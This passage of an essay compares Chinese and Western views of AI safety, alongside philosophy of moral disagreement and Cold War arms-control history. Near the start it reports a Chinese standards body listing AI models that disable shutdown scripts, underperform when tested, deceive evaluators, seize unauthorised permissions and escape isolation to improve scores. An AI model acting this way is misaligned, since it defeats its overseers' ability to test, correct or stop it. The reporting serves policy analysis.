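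In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn to improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of its five principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

TC260 sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. Among the inherent risks, it lists several model behaviours, most of which would be familiar to readers of Bostrom. It warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to complete a task. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out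 of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores.

European regulators would also recognise many of the other entries, such as biased algorithms, poisoned training data and robots that injure people. Some entries reflect Chinese politics and interests. One risk TC260 lists is that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which clearly refers to American policy. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, also points to threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It notes that TC260's criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

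Chinese institutions also rank the dangers differently. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority". In one report, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly general AI could escape control but made this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

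China doesn't fit neatly into either the realist or the pluralist camp. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's finding that the country's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. That is what a pluralist would recommend, but a committee that worries about AI improving itself beyond human control is closer to the realists.

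### One word for safety and security

Calling a shortage of chips a safety problem seems odd in English, but less so in Chinese, where the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies, although not consistently. TC260 translates *anquan* both ways on the title page of its framework, as "Safety" in the framework's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. It lists export controls under a heading it translates as "Inherent safety risks of AI".

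Other translators make different choices. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote about "AI security risks" when it covered the framework's 2025 version. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, keeps both meanings by writing "Safety/Security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* and in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

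Either English word can mislead. A reader who sees "AI safety" may think of machines that escape control when the author mainly means threats from the state's enemies. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed regime security first among six main AI risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*. He warned that hostile forces could use foreign models to spread messages that threatened "political security". But a reader who sees "AI security" may assume the subject is only state power and miss the passages on models that deceive their evaluators. The researcher Wang Yingchun combined both concerns when he wrote that the 2025 version was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

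The ambiguity could cause misunderstanding over a joint statement. If the English text promised cooperation on "AI safety" and the Chinese text promised cooperation on AI *anquan*, American officials might expect to discuss testing methods, while Chinese officials could in good faith raise export controls.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as do German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, a Chinese translator could have left the name unchanged. Speakers of these languages can still tell an accident from an attack. Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion by listing the events they mean, such as a model that copies itself to another company's servers.

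### Chinese research on frontier safety

Concordia AI counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general systems. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 a month over the preceding six months and identifies 11 research groups that wrote a substantial share of them. Concordia's 2025 edition reported a rise from 11 to 26 papers a month over a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. The starting figures differ, perhaps because Concordia changed the period or the criteria. The increase to 26 is 136% from a base of 11 but 73% from 15.

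Chinese researchers worked more on subjects they had barely touched before, including how to align systems more capable than people and how to detect deception by AI. The field is still small, at 26 papers a month. That is 312 a year, equal to about 0.3% of all the AI papers China produced in 2019, and China's total output has probably grown since.

Concordia's counts also depend on what it considers frontier safety. Its topics largely match those of the international field, so a Chinese paper about AI and social stability might not qualify. The figures are good evidence that more Chinese researchers are joining an existing field, but weaker evidence that these researchers would have defined the field the same way on their own.

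Companies have been slower to publish. Of 13 leading Chinese developers in the 2025 edition, nine had issued technical reports, but only three of these gave specific safety results. None gave results for loss of control or for misuse involving chemical or biological weapons.

### Why do the lists of dangers overlap?

Chinese engineers may have discovered the same dangers independently, ideas may have spread from abroad, or officials may have adopted a foreign vocabulary because it served their interests. These explanations can all be partly true, even for a single official.

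The best evidence of independent discovery would be Chinese developers finding a problem in their own systems before anyone abroad had described it. The Qwen team's paper comes close, because the team was studying how to reward its own kind of agent. But American researchers had already been writing about reward hacking for a decade. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". It also quotes Eric Xu of Huawei as suggesting that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they "also feel the risks". If he is right, their concern should grow as their models improve.

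The earlier versions of the framework are hard to explain as independent discovery. Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου* reports that TC260 warned in 2024 that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 TC260 added a sudden "explosion" of intelligence. These were predictions about future machines, and the British mathematician I. J. Good had already written of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

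The spread of ideas explains this wording better, and it can be partly traced. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the Chinese government on AI, published an article with colleagues that drew on Bostrom's book to summarise ways to align AI. Colville reports that Communist Party officials have been studying international theories of catastrophic AI risk. American ideas about arms control had reached Moscow through experts in a similar way. Chinese and Western specialists now also develop some of the concepts together. For example, the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

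Evidence can spread between cultures, as ideas do. TC260's example of a model that broke into outside systems to improve its test score closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. A Chinese official who becomes worried after reading about an American accident has learned something about machines as well as about American culture.

If the adoption were strategic, officials would use the vocabulary mainly with foreigners and drop it when it conflicted with their other interests. Some evidence fits this. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that it mainly represents China abroad and does not appear equipped to test advanced models itself. The association's Chinese name puts development before *anquan*.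 The day after TC260 released Framework 3.0, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it while calling for "true multilateralism" and a leading role for the United Nations (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

The framework's wording also closely follows that of the country's leadership. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent loss of control. Two months later, TC260 listed the same four measures in the same order under its principle on human control. The text is therefore better evidence of official policy than of what the engineers who worked on it believe.

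Chinese companies publish few safety results, which also seems to support the sceptics. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31. But companies may test models without publishing the results, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. A lack of money also limits what Chinese researchers can do. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that charity law and controls on foreign funding leave independent safety groups with almost none. Researchers there may care about a danger but be unable to work on it full-time.

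Domestic regulation is harder to explain as an attempt to impress foreigners, because it imposes costs on Chinese companies and brings little prestige abroad. In May 2026 Chinese regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. According to The Standard, officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

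Officials can reject a way of reducing AI risk and still believe the risk is real. Chinese state media attacked a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". The American government also rejected the proposal. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

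Internal drafts would be the best evidence of why officials chose these words, but outsiders seldom see them. Researchers could instead check whether Chinese developers begin to report kinds of failure that nobody abroad has described, which would suggest independent discovery. They could also trace which foreign works Chinese drafters cite and compare what officials tell domestic and foreign audiences. The hardest test of sincerity will come when regulators have to decide whether to enforce a safety rule that would delay a profitable Chinese model.

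## Does a value's local origin count against it?

A historian could trace the fear of losing control of AI from Bostrom's book to a Chinese ministry, but that would not show whether the fear is justified. Whether a value is justified is harder to settle, because no experiment can show whether a bank ought to let borrowers appeal its decisions. Critics of universal values often suggest that people should hold a value less firmly if they hold it because of where they grew up. Whether they should depends on how their upbringing produced the value and on who disagrees with them.

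### The argument from contingency

Consider a French official who believes that borrowers everywhere should be able to contest a machine's decision. A critic might put this argument to her:

1. If you had grown up in another society, you would probably reject this value and hold a rival one just as firmly.
2. So your upbringing, and no difference in the quality of your grounds, explains why you hold this value and not the rival.
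3. You therefore cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those of the people who hold the rival.
4. Unless you can justifiably believe that, you lack good reason to prefer your value to theirs.
5. It is irrational to keep a belief when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it to a rival.
6. So it is irrational for you to keep this one.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist home in Montreal, gave the best-known version of this argument in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. He imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for each to keep her faith.

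The twins can keep the beliefs they share. Their Christianity comes into question only if they meet a third sister, raised Jewish, and their belief in God only if they meet a fourth, who is an atheist. A plausible imaginary twin is as challenging as a real one. Cohen admitted that he would be disturbed to find a twin of his own, raised in a politically moderate home, who tolerated some inequality.

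Step 2 fails for many beliefs. Someone taught that the earth is round would think it flat if flat-earthers had raised him, but he can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. Cohen's argument applies only where people can find no difference between themselves and their opponents except upbringing.

Such cases also arise outside religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers distinguished analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of words alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied the distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments and rejected them, but most Harvard students of his generation accepted them. He could not believe that this split between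 Oxford and Harvard students was an accident.

People might reply that they know a deeper case for their own view than outsiders do. Cohen considered this reply and concluded that it didn't help, because he could be fairly sure that people at Harvard knew an equally deep case against the distinction.

He was not certain his argument was sound. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) points out that it depends on how strong the reasons on each side are. If the Harvard reasons, judged impartially, are as strong as the Oxford ones, an Oxford graduate should lose confidence at once. But nobody can discover how strong they are by learning who studied where. The French official would have to compare the case for appeals with the case against them, and step 2 does not include that comparison.

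The argument also applies to the people who make it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga pointed out in the 1990s that people who reject religious exclusivism on these grounds would probably not have done so if they had been born in medieval France. If that were enough to make a belief irrational, they would have to give up their own position too.

### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and picturing a snake biting its own tail. The snake was not why chemists accepted the structure, and it would have been a foolish reason to reject it. It is the same fallacy to argue that a right of appeal cannot apply in Chengdu because it is a European idea, or that it must be sound because it has a long European history.

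However, the cause of a belief can also be a reason to hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. So "you believe that because of X" is an objection only if X is no evidence for the belief, which is why critics usually add the word "just".

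Early in his career, Cohen had distinguished the causes of a belief from the reasons for it. According to the philosopher Michael Rosen's *Jerry Cohen an appreciation*, Cohen's first paper argued that it makes no sense to say "I believe this as a Catholic". A person either believes something or doesn't, and a social role may help to explain a belief but cannot justify it. The political philosopher Martijn Boot replied to the later lecture in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which accuses Cohen of confusing cause and reason.

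That charge fits the popular version of the argument better than Cohen's. He said that the people he had in mind had grounds for their beliefs and had reflected on them. His complaint was that neither twin can say why her grounds are better than the other's.

White doubts that facts about a belief's causes have any special power to undermine it. He thinks that much of people's worry about their upbringing comes from discovering that intelligent people disagree with them. Suppose a law lecturer persuaded the French official that borrowers need appeals. If the lecturer's arguments were good, they remain good after the official learns that a different lecturer would have argued the opposite. But the second lecturer's disagreement may count against her belief if he is as able as the first and has looked at the same evidence.

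### When the process is unreliable

The origin of a belief is sometimes a reason to doubt it. If a person reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then learns that the needle is stuck, she no longer has reason to believe the reading. The temperature could still be 20 degrees, so she should suspend judgement until she finds another thermometer.

Self-interest can distort moral judgement in a similar way. A slave-owner who concluded that slavery was good for slaves would probably have reached that conclusion whatever slavery did to them. A bank director who thinks appeals are pointless may have a case, but his salary gives others a reason to check it. In both cases the critic has specific evidence of this influence. The philosopher Katia Vavova (2018) argues that people don't have to revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, and that the mere possibility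 of error is not enough.

An entire moral upbringing is harder to test, because there is no independent standard to check it against. Anyone who asks whether French schools teach sound values has to use some values to judge the answer. A sceptic can reject any test that relies on values, but then no upbringing will count as reliable, whether French, Chinese or Nigerian. This doubt would apply equally to the belief that people ought to respect other cultures, so it cannot count against Western values in particular.

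### When equally well-placed people disagree

If two careful people add the same column of figures and get different totals, each should become less sure of her own. For a question with two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, the probability that the first person is right once they disagree is:

a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Here a is how often the first person is right about such questions and b is how often the second is, and the formula assumes their mistakes are independent. If both are right 90% of the time, the result is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 50%. If the second is right only 70% of the time, the result is 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%, so the first person should lose some confidence but still trust her own answer.

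The number of people who hold a view matters too, provided that they have thought for themselves. Suppose seven people say yes and three say no, and each is right 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, each "yes" multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. The four extra votes for "yes" give odds of about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. But if the seven are only repeating one teacher, they should count as one vote against three, and the probability falls to 31%.

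Upbringing matters a good deal when someone defends a value by citing how many people hold it. If hundreds of millions of people learned a value from the same schools and scriptures, their agreement is much weaker evidence for it than their number suggests. This is as true of Confucian respect for parents as of European respect for privacy.

Applying this to morality requires a way to tell who is equally well placed to judge, but nobody can look up how often an official has been right about justice. The philosopher Adam Elga (2007) argued that people should give equal weight to the views of those they regard as equally reliable, but that in deep moral disputes they rarely regard their opponents that way. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each already has reasons to think the other unreliable on the subject. Elga's argument lets people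 keep their convictions, but a dogmatist could abuse it by treating every disagreement as proof of the other side's incompetence.

Other philosophers, including Thomas Kelly, deny that two equals who disagree must each move towards the other's view. If one of them has weighed the evidence correctly and the other has not, the evidence still supports the first one's view. But both will usually think they are the one who weighed it correctly.

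For the French official, the most useful disagreement will come from people with relevant experience and nothing to gain. If judges in another country have watched individual appeals fail poor borrowers and found that an ombudsman helps those borrowers more, she should take that seriously. A finance minister's objection that appeals are expensive gives her less reason to change her mind.

### Relativism and tolerance

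Some people go further than doubt and conclude that each culture has its own moral truth. Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, illustrates this with a self-driving car whose brakes fail, so that it must hit either a boy who is crossing against the signal or an adult who is crossing with it. A universalist thinks that the right choice doesn't depend on what anyone's society believes. On the version of moral relativism that Pölzler considers, whether a judgement about the car is true depends on the moral beliefs of the society of the person making it. To prove that the car ought to hit the boy, a relativist would have to show that most people in her society believe it.

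The best-known argument for relativism starts from moral diversity. If there were one true morality, then whenever two cultures disagreed, at least one whole culture would be wrong, and relativists find this hard to believe. Pölzler says they must still show that the disagreement is truly moral, since people who disagree about abortion may only disagree about whether a fetus feels pain. They must also show that neither culture was led astray by bias or poor reasoning, and explain why relativism is better than nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths. Pölzler thinks relativists might succeed but regards the question as unsettled. He also cites experiments as evidence that ordinary people become relativists as cultural distance grows, but Sousa and colleagues dispute this reading of the results.

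The example of slavery makes it easier to believe that whole cultures can be wrong. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and most people now would say they were mistaken. A relativist can say that slavery is wrong by present standards, but not that people discovered it had been wrong all along.

Many people are drawn to relativism because it seems tolerant. The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this idea in *Morality* (1972), where he called it "vulgar relativism" and described it as three claims:

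1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" means that a practice helps that society to function or survive.
3. It is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim uses "wrong" in a sense meant to apply to every society, but the first claim rules out that sense. A vulgar relativist can say only that interference is wrong for her own society. If another society flourishes by conquest, her theory implies that conquest is right for that society.

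Pölzler's version has the same result. If most people in a country believe that they should convert their neighbours by force, then "we should convert them by force" is true relative to that country's beliefs. Universalists can hold that everyone has a duty to be tolerant, and so condemn both another country's law and any attempt to change it by force. Pölzler acknowledges that psychologists have found people with universalist views tend to be less tolerant of those who disagree, but this is a fact about temperament and does not follow from universalism.

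Williams did not think people should always accept foreign customs. He gave the example of Cortés's soldiers, who were no moralists but were horrified by human sacrifice in Mexico. In his view, it would be absurd to dismiss their horror as parochial, because it showed they saw the victims as human beings. Their horror did not, however, entitle them to take the country.

Williams did defend a narrower position, the "relativism of distance", most fully in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). It depends on whether an outlook is a real option for a group, meaning that its members already hold it or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because the societies that made those lives possible no longer exist. People can understand such a way of life and still find little point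 in calling it right or wrong. Williams thought judgements about justice might be an exception, so that people could sensibly call even distant societies unjust.

Williams's view does not support governments that ask outsiders not to judge them. He held that geographical distance no longer exempts a society from outside judgement, because societies that exist at the same time now have to deal with each other. French and Chinese officials regulate the same software and attend the same conferences, and people move between their countries. Each country's approach to automated lending is a real option for the other, so both can reasonably ask which is better.

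### European universalism and the uses of power

Critics of universal values often object on political grounds. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein argued in *European Universalism* (2006) that powerful countries had for five centuries presented their own interests as universal truths. He identified three recent forms of this rhetoric: that the West defends human rights and democracy, that its civilisation is superior because it rests on universal values, and that governments have no choice but to obey the laws of the market.

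Wallerstein's main historical example is a debate held in Valladolid in 1550 about Spain's conquests in the Americas. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended them on the grounds that the native peoples were barbarians, that their idolatry and human sacrifices deserved punishment, that Spain had a duty to protect the innocent victims, and that conquest would help missionaries. Bartolomé de las Casas, a bishop who had seen the conquest's effects, replied that every people has its barbarians, that Spain had no jurisdiction over those who had never been its subjects or Christians, and that a rescuer must not do more harm than he prevents. Wallerstein thought that later defenders of intervention had added little to Sepúlveda's case.

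Wallerstein thought global values might exist, so he was not a relativist, but he believed people were far from knowing what those values were and would have to create them together. He hoped for a "universal universalism" to which every region would contribute, and under which people would be suspicious of any justification the strong gave for intervening against the weak. He left its content vague, and it is unclear how anyone would know when a value had passed from European universalism to the universal kind.

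Wallerstein's history does not settle whether the doctrines are true. Sepúlveda was right that innocent people should not be sacrificed, but wrong to infer that Spain was entitled to conquer and exploit them. Las Casas also relied on principles that he applied to everyone, including that a rescue should not cause more harm than it prevents. Wallerstein's own complaint makes sense only if it is wrong for any strong country to exploit a weaker one. That value is universal in scope, and many Europeans learned it from the people their governments ruled.

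Still, the way the powerful use a doctrine can be evidence about their judgement. Conquerors gain from believing that conquest benefits the conquered, so they are poor judges of whether it does. The same suspicion is reasonable when a company that sells AI models declares that everyone needs the same model, or when a state that leads in AI proposes "universal" rules that would preserve its lead. A self-serving proposal can still be good, so the suspicion is a reason to examine it more carefully and to ask the people it would affect.

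### Panikkar's question

Raimon Panikkar, a philosopher and Catholic priest with a Catalan mother and an Indian father, answered yes to the title question of his paper *Is the Notion of Human Rights a Western Concept?* (1982). He argued that no concept is universal by itself, because each takes its meaning from the culture that formed it. He found three assumptions behind human rights: that all people share a nature which reason can discover, that each individual has a dignity which society must not override, and that a just society consists of free and equal individuals. He added that even Westerners do not all accept these assumptions.

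Panikkar compared human rights to a window through which one culture sees a just order. People inside the culture look through the window without noticing it, and need someone at another window to point it out. He advised looking in other traditions for a "homeomorphic equivalent", meaning whatever serves the same function there, rather than for the words "human rights". For classical Indian thought he proposed *dharma*, the order that holds the world together. On this view a person is like a knot in a net, with duties as well as rights, and other living things have claims too.

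An equivalent of human rights can lack the feature that some people need most. For example, a village council may secure everyone's livelihood, as a right would, but give no protection to a member whom the council itself mistreats. Panikkar at least avoids the mistake Donnelly criticised, because he does not say that ancient India had human rights under another name.

One can also accept what Panikkar says about concepts and still think that some claims about rights hold for everyone. Indian mathematicians worked out rules for calculating with zero in the seventh century, and the rules were equally valid in France, where hardly anyone had heard of them. Moral claims are harder to prove than arithmetic, but in both cases it doesn't follow from a concept's local origin that claims made with it are true only there. Panikkar himself did not draw that conclusion, and he described the defence of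 human rights as a sacred duty in the political conditions of his time.

### Pope Leo XIV on AI

The Catholic Church, for example, states where its values come from and still applies them to everyone. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to a Greek news report, Zougla's *Προειδοποιήσεις Πάπα για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he uses the biblical story of the Tower of Babel to warn against a project built on a single authority and a single language, and insists that people with different views and from different social groups must contribute to AI's development. When he presented the letter in May 2026, he said it was a sign of hope that people could listen to one another "with our differences" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*).

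In August, Pope Leo XIV spoke about AI and human dignity to a network of Catholic legislators (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). According to the National Catholic Reporter, he told them that oversight and law should ensure that "no single ideology or interest dictates the values embedded" in AI systems. A critic could ask whether Catholicism is one of these ideologies. Leo can answer, without contradicting himself, that he is trying to persuade people, not dictate to them, but this answer holds only while others remain free to refuse.

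The Pope made more specific demands when he spoke to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes him as saying that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and that giving them legal personhood could hide human responsibility. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight. He also called for shared standards, remedies for any harm, and a way for people to examine and challenge decisions about how AI is developed and used.

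A Muslim judge or an atheist engineer can assess each demand without first deciding whether Leo is right about God. The judge may agree about legal personhood because she wants someone to sue when an AI agent causes damage. The engineer may doubt that anyone knows whether machines can feel, but to dispute Leo's claim he would need an argument about minds, not the observation that it came from Rome. Leo's office also gives neither of them a reason to agree unless they already accept his authority.

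The lawyer David Scheffer notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established international law. This similarity may make the encyclical easier for governments to accept, but it is weak evidence that two traditions independently reached the same conclusions, because Catholic thinkers helped shape the human rights movement of the 1940s.

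The Church's history gives it reasons for caution. In the encyclical, Leo apologises that the Church once legitimised slavery and took so long to condemn it. An institution can preach to the whole world and be badly wrong about what its principles require, even when many of its members are sincere. Leo's admission gives outsiders evidence about how reliable his tradition is, including evidence that it can correct itself.

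Leo comes closest to the universality assumption in a remark reported in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that institutions, especially international ones, are needed to put them into practice. If he meant that people have already worked out sound principles, he may well be right. If he meant that governments already accept them and mean the same thing by them, the interviews by Oguine and colleagues are evidence against him. An institution built on the second belief would soon have to settle disagreements that its founders thought were over.

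### Confidence in a value and confidence in agreement

The French official may also assume that Chinese officials share her view of appeals. Step 1 of the argument from contingency counts against that assumption, because if she would probably have rejected the value had she grown up elsewhere, then many people who did grow up elsewhere probably reject it. She can accept this without accepting any of the later steps. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which gives her another reason to lower her estimate and ask her counterparts what they think.

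She has reason to doubt the value itself only if she learns something more. She might learn, for instance, that her upbringing would have taught her to favour appeals whether or not they were justified, or that people who understand lending as well as she does, and have no stake in the matter, have considered and rejected her reasons. If she learns neither, she can remain as sure as before that a borrower in Chengdu is owed an appeal, though she should expect to have to argue for it.

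## Did the assumption harm arms control and internet governance?

Someone who expects to have to argue for a value can still overestimate what the argument will achieve. American officials made this mistake in the 1960s when they tried to convince the Soviet Union that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. They were mirror-imaging, which means that a state or its analysts expect a rival to reason and rank its aims as they do. Psychologists find the same projection in students, but these officials were professionals with secret information. The two governments still signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, so it is not clear that the mistake did much damage. In 2012, governments split over revising the rules for international telecommunications at a meeting in Dubai, and many people blamed a clash of values.

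### Bombers that were never built

The clearest errors of the early Cold War were forecasts of Soviet forces. In 1955 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 it expected a large missile force by mid-1961. Spy planes and satellites later found a small and primitive force. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the historian Kyle Balzer blames analysts who filled gaps in their evidence by assuming the Soviet Union was like America. They assumed that Soviet factories could produce what American factories could, and that Soviet generals would want a fleet of long-range bombers because American generals did.

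Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Soviet leaders feared another attack from central Europe more than an exchange of attacks with the United States across the Arctic. Until 1960, Soviet missiles belonged to the ground forces, which had little interest in bombarding another continent. From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on weapons that could reach the United States.

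Mirror-imaging fits these errors well, but it was probably not the only cause. The American air force wanted more bombers of its own, and a high estimate of the Soviet fleet helped its case. An analyst who feared being blamed for a surprise attack also had good reason to guess high.

### The case for staying vulnerable

By the mid-1960s many American strategists thought that neither superpower could win a nuclear war and that both were safest if both knew it. A government will not attack, they argued, if it expects ruinous retaliation. The size of the retaliation depends on three quantities:

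warheads that get through = warheads owned × share that survives a first strike × share that gets past defences

Suppose two countries each own 1,000 warheads, of which 40% would survive a surprise attack. Without defences, 400 would reach the attacker. If the attacker builds defences that stop half of them, only 200 get through. The other country would need 2,000 warheads to get 400 through again, and its rival might then expand too. Both would have spent heavily without becoming safer.

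Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A system that could never stop 1,000 warheads might stop the 400 left after its owner struck first, so a government that built one purely for protection could look as if it were preparing to attack.

The conclusion that each country should leave its own cities open to destruction struck many people as perverse. Adler (1992) notes in *The emergence of cooperation* that most senior American officers found such theories "odd". The Soviet general Nikolai Talensky objected in the 1960s that a state relying only on mutual deterrence depends on "the good will and designs of the other side". An American general could have made the same objection.

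### Kosygin and McNamara

By early 1967 the United States had already raised the question of missile defences with the Soviet Union, and Britain then did the same. When Harold Wilson's government asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London that February to consider a mutual halt, he replied that it had put the question "in a very odd way". According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way of killing people. (ABMs are anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down other missiles.)

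In the same conversation, though, Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences prompt the other to build new offensive weapons. He added that defences were very costly and that he did not want to develop them, but he objected that governments would spend the savings on missiles. He wanted a programme for giving up nuclear weapons altogether.

An American official copied this record from British notes, so the wording may not be exact. But on 1 March the State Department sent it to the White House as the best insight it had into Soviet thinking on the subject. The Americans therefore had a fair account of Kosygin's view almost four months before President Lyndon Johnson met him at Glassboro, New Jersey.

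Benjamin Read summarised the exchanges for the State Department in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*. On the morning of 23 June, Johnson asked for talks on controlling ABMs. Kosygin answered that the real cause of tension was offensive weapons. Over lunch the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied as if McNamara had proposed limiting only defences. He asked what humanity would gain if the two countries gave up missile defences and went on building offensive weapons. (Read's text has "defensive weapons" here, evidently a slip.) He said he would agree if McNamara would consider the whole arms race together.

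Kosygin also complained about a recent speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara saw this as a reason not to start building defences, because a defence protects nobody if a rival can cancel it out by spending less than it cost. Kosygin took it as a preference for the cheaper way to kill and called it a "commercial approach". Johnson told him that afternoon that he had misunderstood, but Kosygin said he was still shocked.

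Johnson and Kosygin had the same exchange over lunch two days later, on 25 June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin again refused to discuss "defensive systems only", and Johnson again said that he meant both offensive and defensive systems. Kosygin then gave a different reason for delay. He thought talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, a war on which it was spending more than $20 billion. He also wanted Israel to withdraw from the territory it had captured earlier that month.

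Later writers have made the encounter more colourful. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger writes that Kosygin called the idea of giving up defences the most absurd proposition he had ever heard. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, writes that Kosygin replied that defensive weapons are moral and offensive ones immoral, citing a 2010 article for the Atlas Society. Neither remark appears in Read's summary or in the record of the second lunch. They make it sound as if Kosygin could not follow the American theory, but he had stated its main premise himself in London.

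There was some misunderstanding at Glassboro. The Americans kept raising ABMs first, so Kosygin had grounds for thinking that they chiefly wanted to limit defences. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately agreed that there had probably been a misunderstanding. He also hinted at a long argument inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement raised technical points that diplomats could not answer.

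But even if the Soviet premier had fully understood McNamara's argument, he would still have had reasons to hold back. The United States had far more long-range missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow. A halt to defences alone would have stopped the programme in which the Soviet Union was ahead and preserved the American lead in offensive weapons. Johnson gave an assurance that he meant to limit both offensive and defensive weapons, but he had not yet proposed specific numbers. According to the State Department, Soviet leaders then delayed talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. The two governments were about to announce negotiations when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Mirror-imaging may explain why McNamara expected a lecture over lunch to make a difference, but it explains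 little of the delay that followed.

### Why the Soviet Union signed in 1972

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the US Senate had narrowly approved a missile defence system and the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. The two sides had also swapped negotiating positions. Soviet officials now wanted to limit defences first and offensive weapons later, while the Americans insisted on dealing with both, much as Kosygin had in 1967.

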